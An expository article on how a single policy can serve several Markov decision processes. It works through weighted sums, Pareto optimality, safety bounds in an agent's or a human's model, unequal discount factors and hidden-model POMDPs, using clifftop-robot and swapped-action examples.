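# One policy for several Markov decision processes: weighted sums, safety bounds and the human's model

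## What is a Markov decision process, and why would one policy have to serve several?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) lists robot control, elevators and the clinical management of patients among the tasks modeled this way. An MDP has five parts: the states that can occur, the actions open to the decision maker, the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step before it arrives. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

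Suppose a robot has to cross a clifftop to reach a charging station. From the start it can go along the edge, which takes two steps, or inland, which takes three. The reward is 100 for reaching the station, -100 for falling off the cliff, which ends the walk, and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9. There are six states (the start, one position on the edge, two positions inland, the station, and the foot of the cliff), and the robot has a real choice only at the start.

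A policy is a rule that picks an action. Its value in an MDP is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns there, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. If the robot never slips, the edge route has value 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the inland route 0.9² × 100 = 81. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would change these values to 99 and about 98, so the discount factor determines how much value the detour loses.

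*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sorts policies into nested classes. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far, a Markovian policy only the current state and the time, and a stationary policy only the current state. A stationary policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state; otherwise it may choose its action at random. Stationary deterministic policies are easier to use in practice, because a long history is awkward to store and a doctor would struggle to explain why a treatment was chosen at random. For a single MDP of this kind, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, but that guarantee fails when one policy has to serve two MDPs.

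### Where several models come from

A machine may have several jobs to do at once. Singh and Cohn (1997), in *How to Dynamically Merge Markov Decision Processes*, describe a mail robot that must find recipients, avoid walls and people, and keep its battery charged. Each task is an MDP with its own states, actions and rewards, but the tasks can interfere with each other, as when a workshop machine busy with one job cannot take another. Singh and Cohn merge the tasks into a composite MDP, whose state records the state of every task and whose reward is the sum of the tasks' rewards. All the tasks must have the same discount factor, because otherwise the equation for the composite value would be meaningless. Since the tasks all take place in one world, the robot actually receives the summed reward.

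In other cases there is one task, but the models of how the world works conflict. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2019), in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, plan treatment for blood pressure and cholesterol when published models of cardiovascular risk disagree. The doctor needs one policy without knowing which model best describes what will happen. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2019), in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, use MDPs that share states and actions to represent different scenarios for how a system operates, and look for a single policy that does well across them. "Concurrent MDPs" and "multi-model MDP" are two names for this set-up.

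When experts disagree on how to model a problem that the decision maker can only partly observe, one alternative to averaging over their models is to maximise the reward under the least favourable one. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

An agent may also keep a human's model beside its own. In *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024), the agent plans with one MDP, which is assumed to be true, and has an estimate of another, which describes what the human believes about the agent and its surroundings. The two share states and actions but may differ in what the actions do, what earns a reward and how heavily future rewards are discounted. *Safe Explicable Planning* also assumes that the human is a rational observer, who expects a policy more the higher its value in the human's model. It therefore uses that value to measure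 explicability, the match between what the agent does and what the human expects. Nobody collects the rewards in the human's model, but they matter because a robot that baffles people is a poor partner, even when it is right.

If the human believes that the robot has a one-in-five chance of slipping as it leaves the edge position on the clifftop, the edge route is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) = 54 in the human's model. The inland route's value doesn't change.

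| Route | Value in the agent's model | Value in the human's model |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 90 | 54 |
| Inland | 81 | 81 |

### The weighted sum and what its weights mean

The common way to settle on one policy is to score each candidate π in both models and maximise

w × V_A(π) + (1 − w) × V_H(π),

where V_A is value in the agent's model, V_H is value in the human's model, and the weight w lies between 0 and 1. With more models there are more terms, and the weights still sum to one. The edge route scores 54 + 36w and the inland route scores 81 whatever the weight, so the robot takes the edge when w exceeds 0.75.

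In the literature on multiple objectives, a weight such as 0.75 expresses how important an objective is. Roijers and colleagues point out that such weights are hard to supply, because a planner may be unable to put a price on the view that a new railway line would spoil, and a committee may not agree on any price. Choosing among finished alternatives is often easier than weighing hypothetical ones.

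When the models are competing descriptions of the same system, a weight can be the probability that a model is correct. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, define a policy's score as its mean return over a distribution of possible models. They note that earlier work either assumes the weights are accurately estimated or treats the models as equally likely. In the clifftop example, the threshold then means that taking the edge is the better choice if you are more than 75% sure that the footing is sound.

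The weight can also be a bargaining share. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider people who build one machine to act for all of them but disagree about how the world works. Each person judges the policy by their own beliefs and interests, and the weights set how much each person's judgement counts. Critch and Russell show that a policy maximises the weighted sum exactly when it is best for a single problem in which a coin flip decides at the start whose model governs everything, choosing the first person's with probability w. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives how the machine's priorities must then shift from the agreed starting shares towards the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

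When an agent works beside a human, the weights are hard to read as probabilities. The agent's model counts as true, so the human's model would get probability zero and drop out of the sum. The weight instead has to express how much it matters to meet the human's expectations, and its value depends on the units of the two scores. Doubling every reward in the human's model doesn't change the behaviour the human expects, but it raises the threshold for taking the edge from 0.75 to about 0.86. Hanni and colleagues make a related complaint about earlier work on explicable planning, where a single tuning parameter, the "reconciliation factor", trades off two quantities measured on different scales.

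### Everything a policy can achieve

Each policy has one value per model, so with two models its values can be plotted as a point on a plane. The achievable set contains every point that some allowed policy attains. A policy is Pareto optimal when no other allowed policy is at least as good in every model and better in at least one. Both clifftop routes are Pareto optimal, but the policy of standing still forever is not, since its point is (0, 0).

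Grand-Clément gives a richer example. The agent starts in a state where it can take one of two actions, a₁ or a₂. In the first model, a₁ takes it out of that state for a total return of 1, while a₂ keeps it there and earns nothing. In the second model, a₂ takes it out for a return of 4, while a₁ keeps it there and earns nothing. The discount factor is ½, so each extra step spent in the starting state halves the return from leaving.

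| Policy | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a₂ | 0 | 4 |
| a₂ first, then a₁ | ½ | 4 |
| a₁ first, then a₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Always a₁ | 1 | 0 |

These four points are the corners of the achievable set when policies may use the past. Policies that also choose at random reach the rest of the quadrilateral. The Pareto optimal policies lie on the side from (½, 4) to (1, 2), and the two corners at its ends belong to policies that change their action after the first attempt fails. A stationary policy cannot do that, because a failed attempt leaves it in the same state, where it has to follow the same rule. A stationary policy that tosses a fair coin at each attempt gets about (0.67, 2.67), while a policy with memory can reach about (0.67, 3.33). Whether a policy is Pareto optimal therefore depends on which policies are allowed. Hanni and colleagues, for instance, allow only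 stationary deterministic ones.

Maximizing a weighted sum picks a point on the boundary of this set. If every weight is positive, the chosen policy is Pareto optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. In Grand-Clément's example, the maximum is at the corner (½, 4) when the weight on model 1 is below 0.8 and at (1, 2) when it is above. But Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee a minimum value in either model, so a Pareto optimal policy can do very well in one and very badly in the other.

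### Safe in which model?

A safety bound supplies such a floor. It is a minimum value that a policy must reach in a named model, often a share δ of the best value attainable there. Hanni and colleagues set theirs in the agent's model and impose it from every state s:

V_A(π, s) ≥ δ × V_A*(s),

where V_A* is the best attainable value and the designer chooses δ, above 0 and at most 1. They ask for this in every state because the agent may start anywhere, and because the guarantee should still hold halfway through a task. (The formula suits positive values. Where the best attainable value is −10, a δ of 0.9 demands −9, which no policy can reach.)

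A bound differs in kind from a large weight. Bounds belong to constrained MDPs, which Roijers and colleagues describe as problems of maximising some returns while holding others to stated limits. A policy that misses a limit ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain in one model can make up for any loss in the other.

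Whether a route is unsafe depends on which model sets the bound. With δ = 0.8 in the clifftop example, the best value from the start in the agent's model is 90, so the floor is 72 and both routes clear it. In the human's model the best value is 81, so the floor is 64.8, and the edge route, at 54, fails. The robot takes the same steps along the edge in both cases, but they carry a risk of falling only in the human's model.

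The word can also mislead within one model. If δ is raised to 0.95 in the agent's model, the floor becomes 85.5 and the inland route violates it, although a robot that goes inland cannot fall. The bound sets a minimum return, so it guards against accidents only insofar as accidents are what make returns low. Hanni and colleagues state this openly as an assumption. They also suggest how to choose δ in a larger cliff world of the same kind, where walking the edge returns 94 and the longest detour returns 90, ignoring discounting. Setting δ near 90/94, or 0.957, allows even the longest harmless detour, while a fall would return far less than the floor.

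Hanni and colleagues object that weighted-sum methods, such as those of Singh and Cohn and of Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, can produce policies that breach safety bounds or are of poor quality in the human's model. A policy breaches a safety bound if, in the agent's model, it earns less from some state than the share δ of what the agent could have earned. Poor quality in the human's model means that the agent behaves in a way the human did not expect, and Hanni and colleagues set no minimum for this quality.

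Either failure can occur without the other. With a weight of 0.9 on the agent's model, the robot walks the edge and meets any bound that could be set in that model, but it gets only two thirds of the best possible value in the human's model. With equal weights and δ at 0.95, it goes inland as the human expects, but breaches the safety bound. That breach is harmless; a dangerous one would require the opposite misunderstanding, in which the agent's model correctly shows that a ledge is crumbling and the human thinks it is solid.

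Hanni and colleagues make the objection in a few lines on related work, and their experiments compare their algorithms with brute-force search, not with weighted sums. Half of the objection does not apply to Singh and Cohn's problem as they posed it, because that problem has a mail robot with three errands and no human's model in which the robot could do badly.

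## When does a weighted sum give one ordinary MDP?

Maximising a weighted sum takes no special method when the models disagree only about rewards. If they share states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor, then a policy produces every possible course of events with the same probability in both models. The two values are therefore averages over the same courses of events:

V_A(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_A(sₜ, aₜ)] and V_H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_H(sₜ, aₜ)],

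where E stands for the expectation, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and r_A and r_H are the rewards in the two models. Expectation is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sum, so

w × V_A(π) + (1 − w) × V_H(π) = E[Σ γᵗ (w × r_A(sₜ, aₜ) + (1 − w) × r_H(sₜ, aₜ))].

The right-hand side is the value of π in a single MDP whose reward at each step is w × r_A + (1 − w) × r_H. Grand-Clément derives this for any number of models, and Roijers and colleagues conclude that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal, as in any other MDP.

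The clifftop robot example doesn't qualify, because the human thinks the robot might slip, but in the agent's model it can't. Suppose instead the human knows the robot won't slip, but believes it earns 30 for reading a weather gauge on its first step inland. The edge route is now worth 90 in both models. The inland route is worth 81 in the agent's model and 30 + 81 = 111 in the human's. In the merged MDP the gauge earns 30 × (1 − w), so the inland route is worth 81 + 30 × (1 − w), and the robot takes the edge route when w exceeds 0.7. Scoring each route in both models and then weighting the scores gives the same threshold.

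Extra models add almost no computation, since the merged MDP has no more states than each model had. A standard method such as value iteration can solve it. It starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives. Grand-Clément shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and that the work per pass grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. The resulting policy is best from every starting state, so the designer doesn't need to know where the robot will begin.

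This depends on the score being a sum. Suppose a designer instead scores a policy by the lower of its two values, and the policy earns 3 on the first step in one model, 3 on the second step in the other, and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the lower total is 3, but the lower reward on each step is 0, so no merged reward gives the right answer. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with a different non-linear score and warn that the best policy may then have to depend on past events or choose actions at random.

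### Why the solver picks a corner

The reduction has a geometric side, which explains what kind of policy comes out of it. For each state s and action a, define the state-action frequency

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a),

a count of how often the policy takes action a in state s, in which later visits count for less. A policy's value is then the sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. Here are the frequencies for the two clifftop routes, and for a robot that tosses a fair coin between them:

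| State and action | Edge | Inland | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, towards the edge | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Start, inland | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edge position, onward | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| First inland position, onward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Second inland position, onward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Station, staying there | 8.1 | 7.29 | 7.695 |

Every column adds up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying the 0.9 in the first column by the reward of 100 for reaching the station gives 90, as before.

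The robot has to reach a state before it can act there, so the frequencies can't be chosen freely. The total frequency of each state must equal the probability of starting in it plus γ times the flow into it. These linear equations, one per state, and the requirement that no frequency is negative define a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Grand-Clément shows that the frequencies of every policy, including one that uses the past, lie in this region, and that the corners are the frequencies of stationary deterministic policies.

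Conversely, for any point μ in the region, the stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_b μ(s, b) has exactly the frequencies μ. (In a state it never visits, the policy can take any action.) A policy with memory may act differently on its second visit to a state than on its first, but its value depends only on its discounted frequencies, and some stationary policy has the same frequencies, so memory doesn't increase the best achievable value.

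None of these equations contains a reward, so models with the same transitions, discount factor and starting distribution have the same region of frequencies. Each model's value is a linear function on that region, so the achievable set is a polytope too. It is the convex hull of the values of the stationary deterministic policies. In the gauge example, standing still forever gives (0, 0), the edge gives (90, 90) and the inland route gives (81, 111), so the achievable set is a triangle. The coin toss gives (85.5, 100.5), the midpoint of the side that joins the edge and inland points.

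A linear score on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. If a straight line through all the points with the same weighted sum slides across the triangle towards higher sums, the last part it touches is either a corner or a whole side parallel to the line. Standard solvers use this fact. Policy iteration considers only deterministic policies, and the simplex method for linear programs moves from corner to corner. At w = 0.7, the edge route, the inland route and every mixture of the two tie at 90, so some other solvers may stop between the corners. A slightly different weight breaks the tie, and these solvers then end at one route or the other.

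Grand-Clément also proves that, conversely, when the achievable set is a polytope, every Pareto optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some positive weights. But those weights may not single out that policy. The coin toss is Pareto optimal and maximises the sum at w = 0.7, but both pure routes do too, and no weight makes the coin toss the only maximiser. A designer who wants a point partway along a side therefore can't get it by tuning the weight, which matters later for safety bounds.

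The converse also needs random choice. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each hold a different mineral, and the third holds a little of both. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Whatever the weights, one of the first two sites scores at least 5 and the third scores 4, so a weighted sum never selects the mixed site. If the company may toss a coin between the first two sites, its expected yield is (5, 5), which is better than the mixed site for both minerals. But if it has to commit to one site, the mixed site is Pareto optimal, and the owner might well prefer it to keep two sets of clients happy.

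Solving the weighted problem repeatedly can map the whole Pareto optimal boundary. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2020) extends a procedure of this kind to objectives other than discounted ones. Each run fixes a weight and returns a policy whose values give one achievable point. The run also gives a limit, because no policy can have a higher weighted sum at that weight. The points approximate the achievable set from inside, and the limits bound it from outside. The procedure stops when the gap between them is small enough to answer the question. In the gauge example, three runs suffice. A weight of 1 finds the edge route, a weight of 0 finds the inland route, and a weight of 0.7 confirms that no achievable point lies beyond the line segment joining their values.

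### Merging tasks that compete for the same actions

Singh and Cohn also build one ordinary MDP, but in a different way. Their tasks have separate states, so they can't merge the rewards and keep everything else the same. In their composite MDP, a joint action consists of one action for each task, and each task's state changes according to its own transition probabilities, independently of the others.

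The composite problem is difficult because the tasks compete, so only some combinations of actions are possible. If each task's action could be chosen independently, the best composite policy would follow the best policy for each task. The composite state space also grows quickly with the number of tasks. Three independent tasks with 100 states each give a million composite states.

Singh and Cohn assume that someone has already solved each task alone, or at least has upper and lower bounds on its values. From those solutions they get bounds on the best value V* of a composite state s = (s₁, …, s_N):

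max V*ᵢ(sᵢ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ Σ V*ᵢ(sᵢ),

where V*ᵢ is the best value in task i alone, and the maximum and the sum run over the tasks. The upper bound holds because competition for actions can only reduce what the tasks earn together. For the lower bound, let the most valuable task have its way and give the others whatever actions remain. They may earn nothing, but they can't drag the total down, because Singh and Cohn require every reward to be non-negative.

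That requirement rules out the clifftop's reward of −100 for a fall. Adding a constant to every reward at every step would fix this without changing which policy is best, provided that the constant is still added after a task has ended. It would also loosen the lower bound, since the constant raises the composite value once for every task but the maximum only once.

The algorithm starts from the current composite state and works outwards. When it needs the value of a new composite state, it starts with the two bounds above. It then updates both bounds by value iteration, looking one step ahead. If one action can earn at most 6.5 and another will earn at least 7, the first can't be optimal in that state, so the algorithm discards it permanently. It then moves to a random state that a remaining action can reach. It stops when each state has one action left, or when the remaining actions differ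 in value by less than a set tolerance.

Singh and Cohn prove that this converges to the best policy for every composite state that the best policy can reach. If the machine has to act sooner, it takes the action with the highest lower bound. If a new job arrives partway through, the algorithm treats the existing jobs as one task, with the bounds it has so far, and merges the new job with that task.

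The experiment tested the method on a five-by-five grid with an agent, a predator and a piece of food. The agent earns 0.5 for every step on which it avoids the predator and 1 for every piece of food it eats. The predator always heads straight for the agent, which moves twice as fast. On each step, the agent has a 10% chance of making a random move instead of following its policy. Food reappears at a random place after the agent eats it. Avoiding the predator and finding food are separate tasks with 625 states each. Because the states of both tasks include the agent's position, the composite has 15,625 states rather than 625².

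Ordinary value iteration on the composite took roughly a million backups, where a backup is one update of one state. The merging algorithm started from solutions to the two tasks, which took 5,000 backups each, and reached the same optimum with between a fifth and a quarter as many backups as value iteration. A greedy rule, which looks one step ahead and then adds the values of the separate tasks, needed no further backups but earned clearly less.

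Plain value iteration also followed paths through the state space instead of sweeping all of it, so the saving came from the bounds and the discarded actions. However, each backup in the merging algorithm updates two numbers where value iteration updates one, so the saving in arithmetic may be smaller than the count suggests. The comparison also used a single toy problem, and Singh and Cohn left a real workshop schedule for future work.

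In this construction, the tasks may have quite different transition probabilities, because each set of probabilities describes a different part of the world. The construction doesn't apply to an agent's model and a human's model of the same clifftop. A policy for the product of those two models could depend on two positions at once, one in each model, but the real robot observes only one.

### Unequal discount factors

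Both constructions require a common discount factor, but a human and a robot could easily have different ones. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Mixed Criteria* gives economic examples, such as a production plan in which one cost falls as workers gain experience and another falls as computers get cheaper, at rates that need not be equal.

Suppose two models, each with a weight of one half, differ only in their discount factors, which are 0.5 and 0.9. A reward of 1 at step t then adds (0.5ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2 to the weighted sum.

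| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted at 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Discounted at 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.427 | 0.359 |
| Ratio to the step before | – | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

An ordinary MDP would need the same ratio at every step. Here the ratio rises towards 0.9, so the weighted sum discounts less per step as time passes.

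This can change what the agent should do. For example, an agent might return to the same state every two steps and choose each time between a reward of 10 at once and 14 one step later. At step 0 the delayed reward is worth 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, so the agent should take the 10. At step 2 the immediate reward is worth 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 and the delayed one 0.427 × 14 = 5.98, so it should wait then and at every later choice. This is the best policy, with a weighted sum of about 38.02.

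No stationary policy can do this. Always waiting gives 37.82, always taking the 10 gives 32.98, and a policy that chooses at random with fixed probabilities gives a value between the two. The best stationary policy is therefore to always wait, which falls short by 0.2.

Feinberg and Shwartz proved the general result in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). For a sum of discounted rewards with different discount factors, there may be some ε > 0 such that no stationary policy, even a randomised one, comes within ε of the best value. This can happen even with finitely many states and actions, but then some optimal Markovian policy becomes stationary after a certain step, and they give an algorithm for finding it.

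Models with different discount factors can still be combined into one MDP if the state includes the time. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) describes the construction, which replaces each state s with a pair (s, t), where t is the time, and uses the largest discount factor throughout. To make up the difference, it multiplies each model's rewards at time t by (the model's discount factor / the largest one)ᵗ. The result is a single discounted MDP, so some deterministic policy based on the state and the time is optimal. But this MDP has infinitely many states, because t has no upper limit, so a solver can't simply list them.

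The optimal policy depends on the time step for only a finite number of steps. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the rewards of the impatient model shrink by a factor of 5/9 at each step relative to those of the patient one, to less than 0.3% of their original relative size after ten steps. Eventually, even the smallest mistake in the patient model loses more than any policy could gain in the impatient model. In the example, taking 10 instead of waiting loses 0.9 × 14 − 10 = 2.6 in the patient model, while the best and worst policies differ by at most 4 in the impatient model. At step 0 the 4 could still outweigh the 2.6, but by step 1 it has shrunk to 2.2. From then on, every optimal policy uses only actions that are optimal in the patient model, with ties broken by the model with the next largest discount factor. The solver can therefore find the long-run policy first and then work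 backwards to the first step.

So when discount factors differ, a weight sets how long the less patient model keeps its influence, not a lasting balance between the models. If the patient model's weight in the example is cut from one half to 0.01, that model still dominates by step 9. If the human is the patient one and the designer gives the human's model a small weight, the robot starts out following its own model and ends up following the human's.

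The result also carries over to problems with limits on some of the returns. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, if at least one policy meets the limits, then some optimal policy becomes stationary and deterministic after a certain step. Before that step, it may have to choose at random, but this requires at most as many extra actions as there are limits.

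*A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, by Krass, Filar and Sinha, covers a harder case, which combines a discounted reward with the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. Randomized stationary policies can then beat deterministic ones, and policies that change over time can beat both. There may be no best policy, so their algorithm finds a policy whose score is within a chosen margin of the best score that policies can approach.

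## What changes when the models disagree about what actions do?

If two models disagree about what an action does, the same policy visits states at different rates in each. The merged reward relied on one set of state-action frequencies that served both models. With separate frequencies μ_A and μ_H, the weighted sum is

w × Σ μ_A(s, a) × r_A(s, a) + (1 − w) × Σ μ_H(s, a) × r_H(s, a),

and there is no common frequency to factor out.

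Grand-Clément's example with swapped actions shows what goes wrong. In model 1, only a₁ leaves the starting state, for a return of 1, and in model 2, only a₂ leaves it, for a return of 4. The discount factor is again ½, and the models now have equal weights. Merging the rewards would give a₁ an average of ½ (from 1 and 0) and a₂ an average of 2 (from 0 and 4).

An agent that always takes a₂ never leaves in model 1, so its discounted count of a₂ is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. In model 2 it leaves after taking a₂ once, so the count is 1. The merged reward therefore gives this policy a score of 4 with model 1's transitions and 2 with model 2's. The true weighted sum is 2, so model 2's transitions happen to give the right score for this policy. But they give a score of 1 to an agent that always takes a₁, when the true sum is ½.

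### Averaging the transitions

A tempting way out is to average the transition probabilities as well as the rewards and solve the single MDP that results. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* this shortcut goes by the name Mean Value Problem. In the example, each action now leaves the starting state with probability ½. The value v of always taking a₂ satisfies

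v = ½ × 4 + ½ × ½ × v,

so v = 8/3, or about 2.67. The true figure is 2.

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equally weighted sum | Value in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₂ | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| a₂ first, then a₁ | ½ | 4 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| a₁ first, then a₂ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.17 |
| Always a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The averaged model ranks the two best policies in the wrong order because it overrates persistence. Action a₂ fails only if model 1 holds, and then it fails every time. The averaged model instead treats each attempt as independent, so a retry after a failure appears to have a chance of success. The extra 2/3 in the value of "always a₂" comes entirely from these retries, which can never succeed.

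The value of an action includes the probability of each next state multiplied by that state's value. The average of this product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated across the models. Here staying put happens only in model 1, where further attempts at a₂ are worthless, but the averaged model multiplies the probability of staying put by the value of a future in which those attempts still look promising.

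The averaged model would be correct if a new model were drawn at every step, because Grand-Clément shows that only the expected transition probabilities matter in that case. It's also correct if the disagreement can affect a route only once. In the clifftop example, the averaged chance of slipping is 0.2 × (1 − w), so the edge route is worth 0.9 × (100 − 200 × 0.2 × (1 − w)) = 54 + 36w. This equals the weighted sum because the robot passes the disputed spot once and the walk then ends.

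On a longer edge, the error would return in the opposite direction. Suppose the robot has to pass ten such spots, which are slippery in the human's model and safe in the agent's. With equal weights, the chance of getting across is the average of 100% and 0.8¹⁰, or about 55%. The averaged model has a 10% chance of slipping at every spot, so its chance of getting across is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

### One problem with a hidden model

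The weighted sum can still be turned into a single problem correctly, but the state has to include the model. Before the first step, a random draw picks model 1 with probability w and model 2 with probability 1 − w. The chosen model then governs every transition and reward. The full state consists of the model and the ordinary state, but the agent sees only the ordinary state. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent has incomplete information about the state.

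A policy in this problem can't depend on the hidden model, so it is also a policy for the original pair of MDPs. Its expected return is V₁ if the draw picks model 1 and V₂ if it picks model 2, so its overall value is w × V₁ + (1 − w) × V₂. This is the coin flip in Critch and Russell's result, written as a planning problem. Bovy and colleagues build the same product of models and states for the worst-case objective, but an adversary picks the model instead of a coin.

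Although the model is hidden, what happens can reveal it. Let b be the probability of model 1 given the history so far. If the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

b′ = b × P₁(s′ | s, a) / [b × P₁(s′ | s, a) + (1 − b) × P₂(s′ | s, a)],

where P₁ and P₂ are the transition probabilities in the two models. If the agent takes a₂ and stays put, P₁ is 1 and P₂ is 0, so b′ is 1 whatever b was, provided it wasn't zero. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) has a term for this: the "knowledge" after a history is the set of models in which everything that happened was possible. One failed a₂ cuts the knowledge from two models to one.

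Evidence is often weaker than that. If a₂ worked only nine times out of ten in model 2, one failure would raise the belief in model 1 from 0.5 to about 0.91, and a second would raise it to 0.99.

In the original example, one failure shows which model holds, so the agent only has to choose its first action. It should start with a₂ when b is below 0.8, the same threshold as for the weight.

An optimal policy can depend on the belief and the visible state alone, because together they contain everything in the history that is relevant to the decision. However, the belief may take a new value after every step, so the number of cases for the policy to cover can grow very fast.

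An agent that plans with its own model and a human's takes its own model to be true, and uses the hidden draw between them only to calculate. A policy with memory that maximises the weighted sum will still act as if it were learning which model is true, so the human's model will lose influence as real events contradict it. When the weights are bargaining shares, a person's share shrinks in the same way as events contradict that person's model.

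### What memory buys

Suppose the designer sets a bound of 0.8 in model 1, which is 80% of the best value attainable there, and wants as much as possible in model 2. A stationary policy that takes a₁ with probability x at every attempt has value 2x/(1 + x) in model 1 and 8(1 − x)/(2 − x) in model 2. To reach 0.8 in model 1, x must be at least 2/3, and at x = 2/3 the value in model 2 is 2. Other classes of policy do better or worse:

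| What the policy may use | Best policy that meets the bound in model 1 | Value in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current state only | Always a₁ | 0 |
| Current state and random choice | a₁ with probability 2/3 at every attempt | 2 |
| Current state and time | a₁ first, then a₂ | 2 |
| Current state, time and random choice | a₁ with probability 11/15, then a₂, then a₁ | 2.53 |
| Whole history and random choice | a₁ with probability 0.6, then the other action | 2.8 |

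The policy in the last row takes a₁ first with probability 0.6 and a₂ first with probability 0.4, and switches to the other action if the first one fails. Its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8 in model 1 and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 in model 2. An agent that knows the time but doesn't remember its own actions can't follow this policy, because on the second step it can tell that its first attempt failed but not which action it tried.

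The gap can be larger in a task that repeats. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent returns every two steps to a state where one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The two actions are swapped between the two models. With equal weights on the models, any policy that uses only the state and the time gets an average reward of ½ per round. A policy with memory can use the result of its first action to choose correctly in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted reward is 4.29, compared with 2.37 without memory, and the ratio between the two approaches 2 as the discount factor approaches 1.

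### Which policies a weight can find

If the agent can use memory and choose at random, the achievable set is convex even if the transition probabilities differ between models. The agent can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow throughout, and its value in each model is then the average of the two policies' values. Grand-Clément shows that the agent doesn't need to remember the toss. It can choose each action at random, with probabilities that depend on how likely each policy was to have taken the actions so far. This calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the same rule works in every model.

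*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses convexity to determine whether one policy can reach a given value in each of n models. Its algorithm looks for n deterministic policies that can be mixed to reach all n values. The policy with values (0.8, 2.8) is such a mixture, following "a₁ first, then a₂" with probability 60% and "a₂ first, then a₁" with probability 40%.

A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other allowed policy is better in every model. Grand-Clément proves that if the achievable set is convex, every weakly Pareto optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights, some of which may be zero. The earlier guarantee of positive weights relied on the achievable set being a polytope. When the models have different transitions, the set is certain only to be convex, so some Pareto optimal policies may need a zero weight.

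Zero weights are awkward in practice. With all the weight on model 1, "always a₁" and "a₁ first, then a₂" both score 1, so a solver could return either, even though the second scores 2 more in model 2.

Stationary policies can't toss a coin once and keep following the result, so their achievable set may not be convex. In the swapped-action example, this set is a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0) that happens to bulge outwards, so each point on it still maximises some weighted sum among stationary policies. At a weight of about 0.86 on model 1, the best stationary policy is worth (0.8, 2), which just meets the bound. With memory, the better policy at (0.8, 2.8) lies partway along a straight side of the achievable set, so no weight makes it the only optimum.

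The curve can also bend inwards. Suppose a robot must open two locked doors in a row. Key 1 opens both in model 1, and key 2 opens both in model 2. A wrong key jams the lock, and opening both doors earns a reward of 1. If a stationary policy uses key 1 with probability x at the first door and y at the second, its value, ignoring discounting, is xy in model 1 and (1 − x)(1 − y) in model 2. Tossing a fair coin at each door gives (¼, ¼), and no stationary policy improves on this in one model without doing worse in the other.

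No weight selects the policy of tossing a coin at each door. Its weighted sum is always ¼, while always using key 1 gives w and always using key 2 gives 1 − w, so one of them gives at least ½. With memory, the robot could toss the coin once and use the same key at both doors, scoring ½ in each model. A designer who insists on stationary policies therefore gives up value and may also be unable to find the remaining compromises by changing the weight.

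### Why two models are already hard

Grand-Clément notes that maximising ½ × V₁ + ½ × V₂ over all policies is NP-hard when the transitions differ, whether rewards are discounted or the number of steps is fixed. If a method could solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, it could also be used to solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method. To prove hardness, one shows how to rewrite a known hard problem as a problem of the new kind.

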